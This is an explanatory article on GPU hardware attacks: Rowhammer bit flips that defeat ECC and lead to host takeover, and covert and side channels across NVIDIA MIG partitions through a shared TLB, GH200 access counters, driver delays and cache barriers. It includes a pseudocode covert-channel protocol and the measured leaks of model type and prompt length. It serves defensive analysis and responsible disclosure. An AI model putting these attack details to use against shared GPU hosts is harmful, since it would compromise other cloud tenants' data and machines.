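Memory tags on the GPU would have done little to stop the attack. The attacker flips bits by accessing its own data through valid pointers, so no tag check fails. To access the page table afterwards, the attacker needs a pointer with the page table's tag, but hostile code can try any tag.

Memory tags on the host might have caught the last step of GPUBreach, in which false values from the GPU make the driver access memory out of bounds. The host would need to be an Arm machine with MTE enabled in the kernel, and the driver would need to reach the memory through a tagged pointer. The original version of MTE would not catch an access that starts from an untagged buffer.

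Owner labels are better suited to this attack. If page tables had the driver's label and every request from a kernel carried its tenant's label, the hardware could refuse the attacker's write even though the altered entry allowed it. To stop GeForge, the unit that reads page tables would also have to reject any table stored in a tenant's memory.

The labels themselves would need protection from bit flips, for example by keeping them on the processor chip. This looks feasible if each 2 MB block has a single owner. An A6000 has 48 GB of memory, or 24,576 such blocks, so one-byte labels would take only 24 KB.

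Another possible defence is to keep page tables away from user data. GPUBreach states that its attack can't succeed if the GPU allocates the two in separate memory regions. The driver could therefore give page tables their own colour and leave unused rows around them. This would protect the tables but not another tenant's model weights.

### What error correction prevents

Error correction stopped the first four attacks, and NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence. It repairs a single flipped bit in each protected block of data, and those attacks produced too few flips for two to occur in the same block. On GPUs with GDDR memory, it reduces memory capacity by about 6% and speed by up to 10%.

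With GPUThor, Lin and colleagues measured about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. Earlier attacks activated decoy rows as often as the rows next to their target, because the GPU merges repeated requests for the same data. Lin and colleagues prevented this merging, which let them concentrate activations on the rows next to the target. They also found that the chip's own defence acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, not in every one, as others had assumed.

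With that many flips, some fall close together. The effect depends on how many are in one block:

| Flipped bits in one block | What ECC does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | Repairs it | The data stays correct |
| Two | Detects the error but can't repair it | The GPU crashes after about 10 milliseconds |
| Three | May mistake them for a single flip and change a fourth bit | The program continues with false data |

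Lin and colleagues used Rowhammer on four memory banks of an A6000 with ECC on. They caused 94 errors that ECC could detect but not correct, and one that it did not detect. The GPU crashed about once an hour. If a cloud machine took 18 minutes to recover each time, it would be out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. After nine uncorrectable errors in one bank, the card runs out of spare rows there and reports that it needs replacement.

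The undetected error also let the attacker take over the host completely with the IOMMU on. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in parts of a page-table entry suitable for the attack. After such an error, the attacker's kernel keeps running for about 10 milliseconds and can use the corrupted entry. That was long enough to take over a host with the IOMMU off, but too short for the GPUBreach method to be easy to use with the IOMMU on.

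Lin and colleagues report that the GPUThor attack gained full control with ECC enabled only on the A6000. They rented the other three cards, and the cloud provider didn't let them turn on ECC. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says instead that the attack gained full control on all four cards with ECC enabled.

ECC is still worth having. The whole attack on an A6000 took about a minute without ECC, whereas just finding suitable errors with ECC enabled took about four days on a machine the attacker had to itself. Repaired errors also increase a counter that an administrator can monitor, although Lin and colleagues found that it becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

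NVIDIA doesn't publish its error-correcting code. Lin and colleagues infer that the code protects each 16 bytes of data with 8 check bits, correcting any single bit flip and detecting any two. But a code that does this needs at least 9 check bits for 16 bytes, so either NVIDIA's code fails to detect some double flips or its layout is different.

Implicit Memory Tagging, which hides tags in ECC, uses a single code with up to 16 check bits for 32 bytes. If the errors from triple flips were random, this code would mistake only about 0.8% of them for single flips. The code, rather than the tags, might therefore allow fewer silent errors than the scheme Lin and colleagues describe, but double flips would still stop the program.

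### Is data-centre memory affected?

The largest AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of GDDR6, and no one has publicly demonstrated Rowhammer bit flips on a GPU with HBM. Lin and colleagues found none on the HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 cards they tested. NVIDIA also says the same patterns caused no flips on GDDR6X or HBM2e devices, according to CyberInsider.

This is reassuring about current attacks but doesn't show that HBM is immune. Researchers could have concluded from GPUHammer's eight bit flips alone that GDDR6 was highly resistant too. Each type of memory has its own address layout and defences, which an attacker has to work out first. According to GPUBreach, NVIDIA's notice suggests that GPUs up to the Hopper and Blackwell generations may be affected.

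Data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards can also limit the damage by confining a detected memory error to the program that triggered it, so other tenants keep running. HBM3 and GDDR7 add error correction inside the memory chip. Neither feature reliably stops a triple bit flip that error correction treats as a single flip.

### Responses from NVIDIA and cloud providers

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers in July 2025 to turn on system-level ECC. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that the advice covered products from the Volta through Blackwell generations. Hopper and Blackwell cards with error correction inside the memory chip use it automatically.

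The GPUBreach team informed NVIDIA in November 2025, and later Google, Amazon and Microsoft. NVIDIA replied that it might update its notice, and Google paid a $600 reward. The researchers don't report how Amazon and Microsoft responded.

Lin and colleagues reported GPUThor to NVIDIA in April 2026 and informed the three cloud companies. NVIDIA asked them to wait until 25 August and published a security notice on 21 August. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, told its members to check that ECC and the IOMMU were on and warned that a driver update alone would not fully solve the problem.

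A lasting solution probably has to come from the memory hardware. Lin and colleagues suggest stronger error correction, or chips that count how often each row is activated and refresh its neighbours in time. But a defence can also leak information. *Not so Refreshing* demonstrates side channels on GPUs that exploit refresh management, a feature of modern memory that gives heavily used chips extra time for refreshes.

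### The translation cache that MIG left shared

Attacks on shared structures don't change any data. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, published what they believe was the first such attack on MIG. The attack uses the last-level TLB that partitions share on Ampere GPUs.

Researchers discovered that MIG does not divide the TLB between partitions. They changed a page-table entry in memory without clearing the old translation from the TLB. The GPU kept using the old translation until another program pushed it out of the TLB, then switched to the new one. Programs in other partitions could cause this switch.

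Two programs that should be isolated from each other can use the shared TLB as a covert channel, a hidden way to send messages. Suppose Alice's software contains a malicious library and the attacker rents the partition next to hers. The library sends a 1 by using enough pages to push the attacker's translations out of the TLB, and a 0 by doing nothing. The attacker tells the difference by timing its own memory accesses.

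On a commercial cloud, this channel carried up to 31,000 bits per second with about 99.8% accuracy, and more than 25,000 while the victim trained a neural network. At the higher rate, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8 milliseconds, and sending the 17.4 GB Llama 3 model mentioned earlier would take about 52 days. The channel is therefore much better suited to stealing keys than large models.

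Spying without a helper in the victim's partition is harder because each partition's own TLBs cover so much memory that ordinary programs rarely need the shared TLB level. Zhang and colleagues could still tell which of six machine-learning frameworks a neighbour was using, with 100% accuracy in a preliminary test.

The researchers reported the problem to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA opened an internal ticket but had given them no further news when they published their paper. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, reports that NVIDIA has since said it mitigated the TLB leak on Hopper GPUs.

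Tags and access checks based on owner labels would not have stopped the leak, since both programs use only their own memory. Page colouring would not have helped either. It chooses physical pages, but the virtual address determines which part of the TLB a translation uses, as Li and colleagues explain in their work on STAR. The hardware could instead label each TLB entry with its owner and prevent one tenant from replacing another's entries, which would use labels to divide space rather than to check access.

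### PAGE404 and the Grace Hopper chip

NVIDIA's GH200 combines an Arm CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module, and the GPU can read the CPU's memory directly. To speed up later reads, the hardware counts how often the GPU uses each 2 MB block of that memory. When the count reaches 256, the hardware notifies the driver, which moves the most recently used 64 KB page in the block to the GPU's own memory.

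The GPU has only 256 of these counters, in eight sets of 32. All MIG partitions share them. If a program uses many blocks, the hardware reassigns counters to those blocks and the previous counts are lost. In PAGE404, Nazaraliyev and colleagues used this to send messages between partitions:

```
receiver:   accesses its own page almost 256 times
sender:     for a 1, uses enough pages to displace the receiver's counter
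            for a 0, does nothing
receiver:   makes the last few accesses
            if the page moves to GPU memory, reads a 0
            if the page stays in CPU memory, reads a 1
```

This channel carried 8,500 bits per second with an error rate of 1.5%. With two sets of counters, it reached 15,500 bits per second, but the error rate rose to about 5%.

The second channel is in the shared driver, which must handle each notification before it moves a page. If a neighbour launches a kernel or frees memory at that moment, the move takes longer. Nazaraliyev and colleagues measured the delay by counting how many more times they could access the page before it moved, normally 20 to 30. This gave them a covert channel of 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate.

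Both effects also leak information about a neighbour who isn't cooperating. The counters distinguished ten GPU programs with 94% accuracy, provided the programs used the CPU's memory. Driver delays identified GPU programs and language models with around 90% accuracy or more, and revealed the length of a user's prompt with an average error of 4.6 tokens. Some memory operations on the CPU also delayed the driver, so even a neighbour who ran nothing on the GPU was not fully hidden.

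NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but said it doesn't consider them a security issue. It described the leak as coarse-grained and said untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between processors. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't require the attacker and victim to share it. They add that tenants can affect each other through the driver.

NVIDIA is right that the leak is coarse, since the attack reveals the type of model and the length of a prompt, and not the prompt's words. But NVIDIA's point about NVLink doesn't address the shared counters and driver. If NVIDIA means that operators should not put tenants who distrust each other on the same GH200, then MIG isn't a sufficient security boundary on that chip.

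Page colouring could in principle close the first channel. The physical address of a 2 MB block determines which of the eight sets it uses, so the operating system could give each tenant blocks from a different set. Eight sets, or colours, would be enough for the usual maximum of seven partitions. The operating system would also have to disallow the GH200's 512 MB pages, which cover all eight sets and which the attackers used to find matching counters. The driver channel would remain open, because its delays don't depend on where the data is. Tags and owner checks would again stop neither channel, because neither involves a forbidden access.

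### A leak across a divided cache

Dividing a resource doesn't always stop tenants from affecting each other through it. Gu and colleagues studied an H100's level-2 cache, which MIG divides, and confirmed that one partition could not push another's data out. But they found that when one partition issued memory barriers, which make a program wait until its earlier memory operations have taken effect, a particular kind of read became slower in the others.

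On Hopper GPUs, every kernel launch triggers such a barrier. A language model launches many kernels for each token, so an attacker can work out the answer's length from the slow reads. For GPT-Neo, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters, Gu and colleagues determined the exact number of output tokens with 97.4% accuracy. They tested answers of 30 to 100 tokens and assumed the server handled one request at a time. With several requests at once, the attacker can't reliably tell which length belongs to which prompt.

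This is the closest thing to a test of page colouring against these attacks. MIG gives each partition separate cache space and memory channels, as complete colouring would, but the leak remained. NVIDIA told Gu and colleagues that Blackwell GPUs have stronger isolation that weakens the signal, but gave no details of any fix for Hopper. The researchers could not test MIG together with NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode because the required driver was not yet available.

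### Why dividing the listed parts is not enough

The parts that NVIDIA lists as separate under MIG hold or carry most of a tenant's data. But each request also depends on parts that translate addresses, count accesses and keep operations in order. Such a part can leak information even if it never holds the tenant's data, as long as one tenant can change how quickly the part responds to another.

New hardware also adds shared parts. NVIDIA introduced MIG in 2020, before the GH200's page-moving hardware existed. The GH200 has a Hopper GPU, but Hopper's protection for the TLB does not cover the GH200's access counters. Partitions also share the PCIe bus, which usually connects a GPU to the host. Researchers have used it to spy on other partitions, although Gu and colleagues note that this is difficult when a model fits entirely in GPU memory and needs little data from the host.

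Hardware partitions also can't separate tenants inside the driver. NVIDIA's vGPU software gives each virtual machine its own guest driver, but Nazaraliyev and colleagues report that it doesn't support Arm systems such as the GH200.

Designers can search for such leaks without knowing in advance which part is responsible. Gu and colleagues ran an almost idle program in one partition and monitored it with NVIDIA's profiler while they varied the activity in another. Unexpected cache requests in the idle program's measurements led them to the barriers. Finding no interference would be weaker evidence, because the profiler can reveal it only in the parts it measures.
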